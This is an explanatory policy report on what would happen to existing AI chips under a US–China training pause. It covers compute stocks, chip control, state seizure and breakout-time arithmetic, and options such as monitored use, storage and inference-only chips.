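# Existing AI chips during a pause: seizure, sabotage and the mutual ability to destroy hardware

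## AI chips, training and what a pause would stop

An AI pause is an agreed stop to the training of more capable AI models, though existing models may stay in use. If the United States and China agreed to a pause, their data centres would still have their chips, power, cooling and networks, and many of the chips would be serving customers. Either government could order training to resume. Its breakout time, the time it would then need to reach the capability that the agreement forbids, would depend heavily on how many chips it could command. Some proposals for a pause therefore cover existing chips as well as training. The most drastic is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), under which each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down.

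No government has agreed to a pause, but the idea gained ground inside the AI industry during 2026. Employees took it up in a letter in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed, the news agency ANI reported that month. Pacing is a weaker demand than stopping, but President Trump rejected even that, vowing at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. These talks do not oblige either side to stop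 training. A common objection to a pause in Washington is that China would carry on regardless. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Rodriguez answers that China keeps up only with American help, especially chips. An agreement that bound both countries would address Sacks's objection more directly, provided each could be confident that the other's chips were not being used for training.

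### Training and inference on the same hardware

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To set the weights during training, chips run text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat the process many times. In inference, chips use the finished model to compute answers to users' requests, and the weights stay fixed.

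User requests are largely independent of one another, so an operator can spread them over many small groups of chips in different places. Training is harder to spread out because thousands of chips work on the same model at once and must exchange results at every step before the next can begin, so one slow connection delays them all. Developers therefore want very many chips with fast links, preferably on one site. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that greater capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

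Training takes months because it requires so much arithmetic. For illustration, a run that occupies 100,000 chips for 100 days uses ten million chip-days, which would take a single chip about 27,000 years. Adding chips shortens the run, but by less and less, because the chips also have more results to exchange.

The term "AI chip" covers graphics processors, such as those of the American company Nvidia, and custom designs, such as Google's TPUs. To add them up, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on chip specifications, and real performance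 can differ. Below, "compute" means computing capacity for AI, measured in H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI measures chips in 8-bit operations because it understands that the major developers now use 8-bit formats widely for both training and inference, so one figure can stand for a chip's capacity in both. A training-capable chip is one that a developer can practically use, in large numbers, to train frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. An inference-only chip is designed to run models and is impractical for training. The chips in the big data centres are mostly training-capable, and Epoch AI describes the sites as places where companies may experiment on, train and deploy models. Hardware is improving faster for inference, but this does not make it worse at training. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long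 tasks on their own) at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and inference for around one billion users. A pause would leave the inference running, and governments would be reluctant to shut it down. The effect on research and development would depend on the wording of the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on final runs alone would therefore idle fairly few chips and let the company keep refining its methods. A ban that also covered experiments would idle far more chips or move them to serving customers, where they would remain just as capable of training.

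Either way, the pause builds up a compute overhang, meaning unused compute and known methods that a violator could apply immediately. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### The stock of AI compute

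Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were in operation. The second figure is lower because it assumes that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at that date, so monitoring only the leading laboratories during a pause would miss more than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used for work that few people associate with frontier AI. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta run large models to choose advertisements and recommend content.

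The total has grown a good deal since then. Extrapolating the 2.6-fold yearly growth through 2026 gives a stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s, a tenth of the worldwide total sold up to the end of 2025. An agreement that stopped training but not chip production would let the overhang grow every quarter. Demand might fall once nobody could buy chips for training, but companies would still buy many for inference.

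Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in all other countries combined.

The gap between the United States and China is wider when chips are counted by owner. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter, several times as much as all Chinese companies combined. The Chinese share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through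 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total.

The American advantage is about seven to one by location and about fourteen to one if the five companies are compared with all Chinese owners. 80,000 Hours gives sixteen to one. The ratio by location is probably the most relevant to a pause, because a government that broke the agreement could seize any chips on its territory, whoever owned them. The smuggled chips would be hard for inspectors to account for, because they officially never arrived and nobody has a reliable register of them.

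In November 2026 the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle had about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI infers most of these numbers from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

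Power is also a poor guide to a site's computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power, about 18% as much as Colossus 2. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has only 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has close to 1.2 million. Horinger has less capacity for its power because Huawei's Ascend chips do much less computation per unit of electricity. Its capacity today roughly matches that of the largest data centre in the world in August 2024, a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

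If a million H100-equivalents can support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, Horinger has room for at least one or two. But frontier training runs have grown much larger since GPT-4. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025, which was about two million if smuggled chips make up a third of it. A violator with Chinese hardware would have to combine many sites for a run of that size, or accept a smaller or longer run.

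Monitoring chips or destroying them requires knowing where they are, and public information is incomplete. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Governments doubtless know more, from intelligence and company records. But the remaining 56% includes many smaller data centres, and Epoch AI says that those below 100 megawatts are harder to find. During a pause, these smaller sites could be used to hide a lot of compute. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 100 megawatts would power more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

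### Who controls a chip

The phrases "China's chips" and "America's chips" do not distinguish between several kinds of control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. At least four parties have some power over a given chip, and they can be in different countries.

The owner decides whether to sell the chip, rent it out or keep it for its own work. But Epoch AI notes that developers and outside investors sometimes co-own a data centre with the technology company whose name is on it, and that a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan.

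The operator's staff manage the building's electricity, cooling, network and administrator accounts, so they can lock a customer out or switch a hall full of chips to another task. A state that wanted to resume training would need these people, or others who could do their work.

The host state has police, courts and emergency laws, and can send officers into the data center even if it doesn't own the chips.

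The supplier designed the chip and provides its software, updates and successors. Its influence over chips already installed is mostly indirect, because they keep working without updates. But it can withhold the next delivery, and its home government can order it to do so.

Washington has begun to use that last form of control. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, data-centre companies that already rent to Chinese customers have ninety days to obtain licences or face restrictions on future exports, though they keep the chips they already own. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule.

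The trade that the rule addresses involves all four parties and a fifth, the American company that designs the chips. A cloud company owns the chips, and another firm may run the building, which is in Malaysia or another Southeast Asian country. The user is a laboratory in China that sends its instructions over the internet. Renting chips is normal in the United States too. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. The user controls what the chips compute from day to day, but loses that control as soon as the owner, the operator or the host state cuts off access.

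ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplies about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the part suited to training the most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. If China broke a pause agreed with another state, it could not send soldiers to data centres abroad, so the chips there would add less to its breakout capacity than the same chips at home. But a Chinese laboratory could secretly train on them for as long as the data centre's owner did not ask about the work, and the government best placed to inspect the site might not have signed the agreement.

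## How a state could seize existing chips and resume training

In a seizure, a state takes exclusive control of chips that an agreement had placed under limits or monitoring. It may use police or soldiers, at home or abroad, and it must then start training on the chips before the other parties stop it. A laboratory that trains secretly in a rented data centre has not seized the chips, because their owner still has them.

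### From the gate to the first training run

The work needed to seize chips and resume training depends on what states had done with the chips under the pause agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how states would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where equipment would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

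A government that wants to break out of a pause agreement first has to take control of the buildings that house the chips. On its own territory, this may take only an order to the operator and some guards at the gate. Moving the chips into a few large sites makes inspection easier, but it also means a government seizing them has fewer sites to secure.

Next the state has to shut out the inspectors and cut off their cameras and sensors. The other parties would almost certainly notice, so a government might delay this step for as long as possible. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which the violator tampers with the monitoring, starts training in secret and keeps copying the results to other sites. It also prepares to defend its data centres for when the others notice. It shuts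 out the inspectors last, when much of the training is already done.

The chips then need power, cooling and fast connections. If they were serving customers, the power and cooling are already on, and the operator only has to move or drop those customers. If the agreement kept the chips switched off, staff must restart and test them. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a centralised site lets its operator cut power to every chip from a single point, and whoever controls that point can also turn the power back on.

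Connecting the chips may take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses proposals to limit the bandwidth between chips so that nobody can combine them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. If this is done by leaving out cables and switches, the state has to find and install them for hundreds of thousands of chips. The paper also describes chips that slow down or stop when nobody renews a cryptographic licence. A state that seized such chips could still be unable to run them, unless it had secretly disabled the mechanism beforehand, which Forethought considers possible.

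Loading a saved model is the quickest step. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in under 15 minutes. Because weights are so easy to copy, he thinks a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a model. The violator also needs the training code, the data, and the practice tasks and automatic graders that developers use in the later stages of training. These are larger and messier than the weights, but a company that had stopped training only because of a treaty would probably have kept them.

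Engineers would then normally begin training with small test runs, because a fault in the data or the network can ruin weeks of work on the full cluster.

A state could instead try to train entirely in secret, using chips it hid before the agreement. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China that slows AI development until 2040. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan cites the AI Futures Project's modelling and says a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. He gives such a project roughly a 10% chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. He puts the chance of the deal dissolving or seriously degrading by then at about 50%. If those guesses are roughly right,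 a plan for the pause has to deal with open seizure at least as much as with hidden chips.

### Chips at home, chips abroad and captured chips

A government that seizes chips on its own soil is usually missing the fewest of the things it needs to resume training. The United States has jurisdiction over the companies that own most of the chips, the engineers who run them and the weights of the most capable American models. Its main difficulty would be getting researchers to cooperate. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. An open seizure would remove the need for secrecy, but some of these researchers might refuse to work or might leave the country.

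China also has its own laboratories, staff and models, but fewer chips. American suppliers would stop sending it spare parts. This would matter little over a breakout of a few months, but hardware failures would accumulate over several years.

A country such as Malaysia, which hosts chips for foreign operators, would be in a weaker position. It could occupy the data centers, but the operators' engineers might go home, and it has no frontier laboratory to take over. It could download an open-weight model and try to improve it, but its simplest option might be to offer the chips to a state that has a frontier laboratory.

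An owner that wants to retake chips abroad already has the software, the weights, the staff and often remote access to the machines, but once the host government objects, it must negotiate, carry the chips home or send troops. Plan A would deliberately make this situation common. By Forethought's account, it would put nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought fears that a violator could disrupt the other side's military operations and fly in troops to protect its data centres, and suggests banning each country's forces from anywhere near its own sites. Troops holding the buildings would still need a power supply that the host could not cut. A large site draws as much electricity as a city, so troops could not fly in enough generators to run it.

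Fighting may ruin the data centres an invader hopes to capture. In March 2026, the Associated Press reported that Iranian drones had damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services. Defenders could also tear out cables, erase the model weights and lock the administrator accounts before they left. The invader would then have some working chips but not the staff, passwords or spare parts to run the whole site. If it already had a frontier laboratory at home, it could supply its own model and engineers. It might do best to ship the surviving chips to its own data centres, though this would take time and require buildings with spare power. Without such a laboratory, it would gain little beyond denying the chips to someone else.

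### A worked example of breakout time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists about 400 open questions for others to research. One is how long a state would need to build a data centre, make chips or reach a given level of AI capability. A rough calculation is still possible for existing chips, because an estimate exists for one recent model.

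William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. Fithian is a co-author of a proposal for a ten-year "hardwired" pause, in which factories would make inference-only chips instead of training-capable ones. At five months, his estimate comes to

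100,000 chips × 5 months = 500,000 chip-months.

If training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, 500,000 similar chips would finish in one month. If the original training took four or six months instead of five, they would finish in about 24 or 36 days. Because Fithian said "more than" 100,000 chips, the total work could be well above 500,000 chip-months.

The real time would be longer, because training steps have to follow one another, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* notes, and extra chips do not remove the waiting between them. Breakdowns are also more frequent in a larger cluster because it has more chips. If the state has seized several sites, the links between them will be slower than those within a building. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI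 Compute*. A model with a terabyte of weights has a hundred times as many parameters, about a trillion, if each takes one byte. A state could do better than the start-ups by laying dedicated cables between its data centres, but probably not as well as it would with a single site.

There is also the time before the main run, for restarting the site, testing and choosing the training recipe. A fuller formula is therefore

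breakout time = preparation + work ÷ (chips × efficiency × algorithmic gain).

Efficiency is the share of the ideal speed that the cluster reaches. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which the computation needed for a given model has fallen since Astra was trained. Suppose preparation takes two months and efficiency is 60%. With 500,000 chips like Astra's, the results are as follows.

| Model to be trained | Ideal scaling | With preparation and losses | The same, after a threefold algorithmic gain |
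|---|---|---|---|
| As much work as Astra | 1 month | 3.7 months | 2.6 months |
| Ten times as much | 10 months | 18.7 months | 7.6 months |

The second row probably matters more. A state that already had a model like Astra would gain nothing by training another. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen estimate that training a model well beyond Astra would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They conclude that a cheat would have to deceive the world for a long time about what those chips were doing. A government that seizes its chips openly would not need to deceive anyone, only to finish training before other states act.

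In the first row, preparation takes more than half of the total time. Doubling the number of chips would save 25 days without the algorithmic gain and eight days with it. Delaying the restart, for example by removing cables, would therefore hinder a quick repeat of a known model more than a modest cut in the number of chips would. For a much larger model, the cut in chips would be the greater hindrance.

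Algorithmic progress is the least certain part of the calculation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen 3- to 60-fold each year. After one year at the top of that range, matching the model with ten times Astra's training compute would take about eight days on the 500,000 chips, plus preparation. Those rates come from years in which researchers had plenty of chips for experiments and strong reasons to publish or compete. Progress would probably be slower in a pause that limited both the chips and the incentives. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Plan A would let research continue in public and have an international consortium decide which new methods were too dangerous to use. A violator could then apply all the banned methods at once, without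 having to discover them.

China's position shows how much the type of chip matters. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, against OpenAI's 1.7 million. By these estimates, Fithian's statement to Nautilus that the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI is true only if smuggled chips are excluded. If each of the chips that trained Astra was as fast as 2.5 H100s, a plausible figure for recent hardware, the run took 1.25 million H100-months. All of China's chips together could then repeat it in about 19 days under ideal scaling, but they would not come close to that because they are spread across many sites and are of several types. The Horinger data centre avoids that problem, but would need more than 15 months on its own.

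### How long should breakout take?

Negotiators made a similar calculation about Iran's nuclear program. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from an estimated two to three months, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. This "breakout time" is the enrichment work needed for a bomb divided by the capacity of Iran's centrifuges, much as the time to finish a training run is the chip-months needed divided by the number of chips. To lengthen it, Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium and put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage under inspection. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and by 2022 American officials estimated its breakout time at a few weeks.

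A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before the meeting between Trump and Xi, applies the same idea to AI but asks for two to three years. Under the proposal, an AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. The longer period is mainly a margin for error. A given number of centrifuges enriches uranium at a steady, well-known rate, but each better AI model helps its developers build the next, so progress speeds up in ways that are hard to forecast. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. He considers one year the minimum because governments and international bodies react slowly.

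The one-year standard for Iran covered only the time needed to get the material for a weapon, and building the weapon would have taken longer. The AI standard covers the time needed to reach the dangerous capability itself, after which a copy can spread within minutes. Some of the extra one or two years in the AI standard therefore makes up for the weapon-building stage that the nuclear standard left out.

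Suppose the dangerous capability needs a single training run with ten times as much computation as Astra. With two months of preparation and 60% efficiency, a state could have no more than about 380,000 chips of the kind used for Astra if breakout is to take at least two years. That is about 950,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2 alone. The United States had about 14 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to put more than nine-tenths of them out of reach. A threefold algorithmic gain would lower the limit to about 320,000 H100-equivalents. If the dangerous model needed a hundred times as much computation as Astra, the United States could keep about two-thirds of its 14 million. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a violator might need several runs. But a two-year standard looks hard to combine with leaving most American chips in place,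 connected and ready to train.

The September proposal would limit models as well as chips. Its author thinks that, at the current pace, self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so a pause that only froze today's models would miss his target. He would have developers destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5.1. In his rough example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and a given number of chips has about the same breakout time as one that permits only the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. Barnett's point about copies is a serious problem for this trade-off, because a rival cannot be sure that the weights are gone. Chips are easier to account for because they have serial numbers and take up space. Open-weight models also limit how far a pause can reduce the capability of available models, since nobody can recall them. The author estimates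 that they are six to eight months behind the leading closed models.

### A stock that keeps growing

All of these figures assume a fixed number of chips, whereas Plan A restricts software improvements from about 2030 but lets companies keep building more chips. It relies on mutual destruction to deter anyone from misusing them. Forethought's critique compares these chips to dry tinder. It warns of what AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves vastly within months or years, mainly because AI systems find ways to use existing compute more efficiently. Plan A would pause software just before such an explosion. If the agreement then failed, the explosion would start with far more chips than it would have had in 2030.

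Forethought takes its growth rates from the scenario. The stock grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, or about 100-fold in total. It grows at the same rate for one more year and then by about 0.2 orders of magnitude (1.6-fold) a year for six years, which multiplies it by roughly another 100 by 2040. Forethought also adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the burst about five times as fast. Compared with 2030, the burst would therefore be about 25 times as fast in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 625 times as fast in 2040, after four. Forethought rounds the second figure to 600. A burst that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

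The result is very sensitive to the fivefold assumption, because the calculation multiplies it by itself at every step.

| Speed-up per tenfold rise in compute | A one-year burst in 2033 (100 times the compute) | A one-year burst in 2040 (10,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 10 weeks |

The speed-up also depends on how fast the chip stock grows. Plan A gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, which alone puts the speed-up in 2040 anywhere from about 240 to 1,600. Fivefold yearly growth in the early 2030s is also nearly twice as fast as the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured. Three years at 2.6-fold would multiply the stock by about 18 and the speed of the burst by about seven, so a one-year burst would take seven weeks.

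A more basic objection is that some work takes time no matter how many chips are available. A reader who replied to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the example of a task in which a week passes between an attempt and its result. If such waiting makes up only a tenth of the one-year burst, the burst can never take less than 36 days. It would last about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. The speed-up in 2040 would therefore be about tenfold instead of 600-fold, and the second 100-fold increase in compute would have made very little difference.

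Another reply is that present AI systems learn deep new skills only when developers retrain them, and that retraining is much slower than producing ideas. Even with a hundred times as many ideas, research would then be held up until the next model was trained. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 600, but a weaker one for 2033, because more chips would also shorten retraining, up to a point. Nobody has observed AI research with 10,000 times today's compute, so a rule that holds for the first tenfold increase may fail long before the fourth.

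The arithmetic may understate the danger because it assumes that a burst would happen in 2030 anyway, only more slowly. Forethought also considers the possibility that a shortage of compute would have prevented a burst altogether, in which case the growing stock would create a new danger. Even under the more cautious assumptions, a burst would last five to seven weeks, which would leave governments little time to agree on a response.

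A pause that froze the stock of chips would avoid this growth, but breakout time would still shrink as software improved. If software efficiency tripled each year, Barnett's lowest rate, three years of unrestricted research would cut the compute needed to train a given model 27-fold. If the chip stock also grew 100-fold, a violator could train that model 2,700 times as fast, ignoring waiting and other losses. The hardwired pause comes close to a freeze, since it would end production of training-capable chips and gradually phase out the old ones.

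*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defends compute growth during a pause. In its model, a laboratory whose compute grows while it waits reaches its next milestone late by the full length of the pause, but catches up on later ones. An early 12-month pause lowers the total risk because the laboratory then spends less time with each of the more dangerous systems. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about 13 months. The benefit also depends on assuming that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. The paper acknowledges that if haste is more dangerous than that, catching up faster could add risk. The laboratory in the model also resumes work in an orderly way, which a state racing to finish before its chips are destroyed would not.

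Plan A argues for adding chips because developers could use the extra compute to make AI safer, by running very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in internal codes people cannot follow. Forethought accepts that this is a big advantage and is unsure whether adding chips or freezing them is safer overall. Another drawback of a freeze is that it leaves progress to software, which leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought still leans towards freezing the hardware first, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could undo a freeze by allowing more chips, though building them would take a while, whereas undoing growth would mean destroying data centres and factories that much of the economy had come to depend on.

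## What could be done with the chips: monitored use, storage, phase-out or destruction

A freeze on new chips would leave tens of millions of old ones in the world's data centres. The parties to a pause could let these chips run under inspection, switch them off, gradually replace them with chips that cannot train models, or scrap them. The options that leave a state less to gain by seizing the chips generally cause larger losses for their owners.

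### Monitored use

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the MIRI draft. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By the rough figures given earlier, GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 3,000 times the limit.

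To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site. Each party would have 120 days to find, list and gather its clusters. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A more detailed timetable in an appendix starts with the largest clusters.

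| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to break the limit, but on this schedule the smallest clusters would miss the 120-day deadline by a year or more. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

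Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into bigger sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a country gathered 1,000 clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents each into one site, inspectors would have one site to watch instead of 1,000, and other states could disable the chips more easily if the country broke the agreement. But the country would also have a site nearly as large as Colossus 2, in place of scattered clusters that were hard to combine. If it seized the chips, limits on the bandwidth between them would only delay it. The draft tells states to avoid having too many sites but sets no maximum size per site. A maximum would make seizure less rewarding but require more inspectors.

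A state could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to make all its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment permanently inoperable, or transfer them abroad under control approved by the Executive Council. This duty covers everything on the state's territory, so a host such as Malaysia would have to give up foreign-owned chips too, and the draft has no separate rule for returning them to their owners. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so if either country were leaving, it could apparently block the arrangements for its own chips. A state that planned to resume training would also have little reason to give notice at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

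A state that seizes chips gains the most under monitored use, because the chips are already running in powered, staffed data centers. Owners also lose the least this way, since they can still sell inference. But they would have to let foreign inspectors into their buildings and stop most research and development, which took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether those inspectors could tell inference from training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three technical checks and argues that at least one would have to work very well. Operators could prove that declared work used more than 95% of the chips' computation, leaving little for secret training. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run lost its progress. Or inspectors could rerun the declared work and compare the outputs closely enough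 to cut the room for hidden data to below 0.01%. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states don't need such tools, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the laboratories and read staff messages and work logs. A large training run would be hard to hide from people in the same offices, but inspectors could only report what they saw, and a government that openly seized the site could expel them.

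A simpler rule would also spare inspectors from having to distinguish permitted experiments from forbidden ones. For a pause within the United States, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could be required to devote all their compute to inference for outside customers, as a stopgap until better measures are ready. However, such a rule would not help with undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips. A small hidden site could therefore use an existing model for banned research, and inspectors could rule this out only by monitoring virtually every relevant cluster.

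### Storage

If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the parties can switch them off. Barnett treats this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. The MIRI draft requires operators to power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

That clause might apply to many chips at first. Scher and colleagues think secure remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop, and that until then each site would need permanent inspectors or would have to stay off. They also note that AI chips typically last only a few years in service. Some could therefore spend most of their useful life in storage.

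Storage is much easier to check than monitored use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw about 70 megawatts, and a meter on the power supply would show immediately if someone turned them on. Inspectors would still have to examine the chips from time to time, because thieves or officials could take working ones and leave broken ones in their place.

A state that seized stored chips would get them in working order, but how soon it could use them would depend on where they were. If they were still in their racks, engineers might need only to restore the power and test them. If they were in a warehouse, the state would have to move and reinstall them. If it had 500,000 chips in servers of eight, crews installing 1,000 servers a day would need about two months, and other governments could watch the lorries carrying them. Storing chips away from their data centres therefore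 gives other governments more warning without destroying any hardware. Plan A also puts some chips in storage, but to keep a reserve that the other side cannot easily destroy.

The owners lose all income from inference while the chips are off. Laboratories might lose less of their technical lead. In a discussion of an American slowdown, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect. This would do little to help a cloud company that had borrowed against its chips. Governments would probably have to compensate the owners, and Scher and colleagues suggest that they could buy some chips outright.

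### Phase-out

Under the hardwired pause, factories would switch to inference-only chips, which would let inference continue while removing the ability to train. More than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen, proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday explains that training needs certain operations that an inference-only chip would restrict, presumably the ones that calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Designers could go further and make chips that run only approved models.

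The extreme case is a chip with one model built into its circuits. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes a chip by the start-up Taalas that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It produces nearly 17,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second, reportedly about 48 times as many as Nvidia's processors. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August. Users can add a small set of extra weights to the model, but any larger change requires a new chip. In their Mint article, Fithian and his colleagues say that such chips are less attractive today because developers replace frontier models so often, and that a pause would remove this drawback. Building the approved model into chips would also make mistakes harder to correct, because a software update might not be able to fix a serious flaw. The Taalas chip is weak evidence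 that this would work for frontier models, since a model with a trillion parameters is more than 100 times as large as the one it runs.

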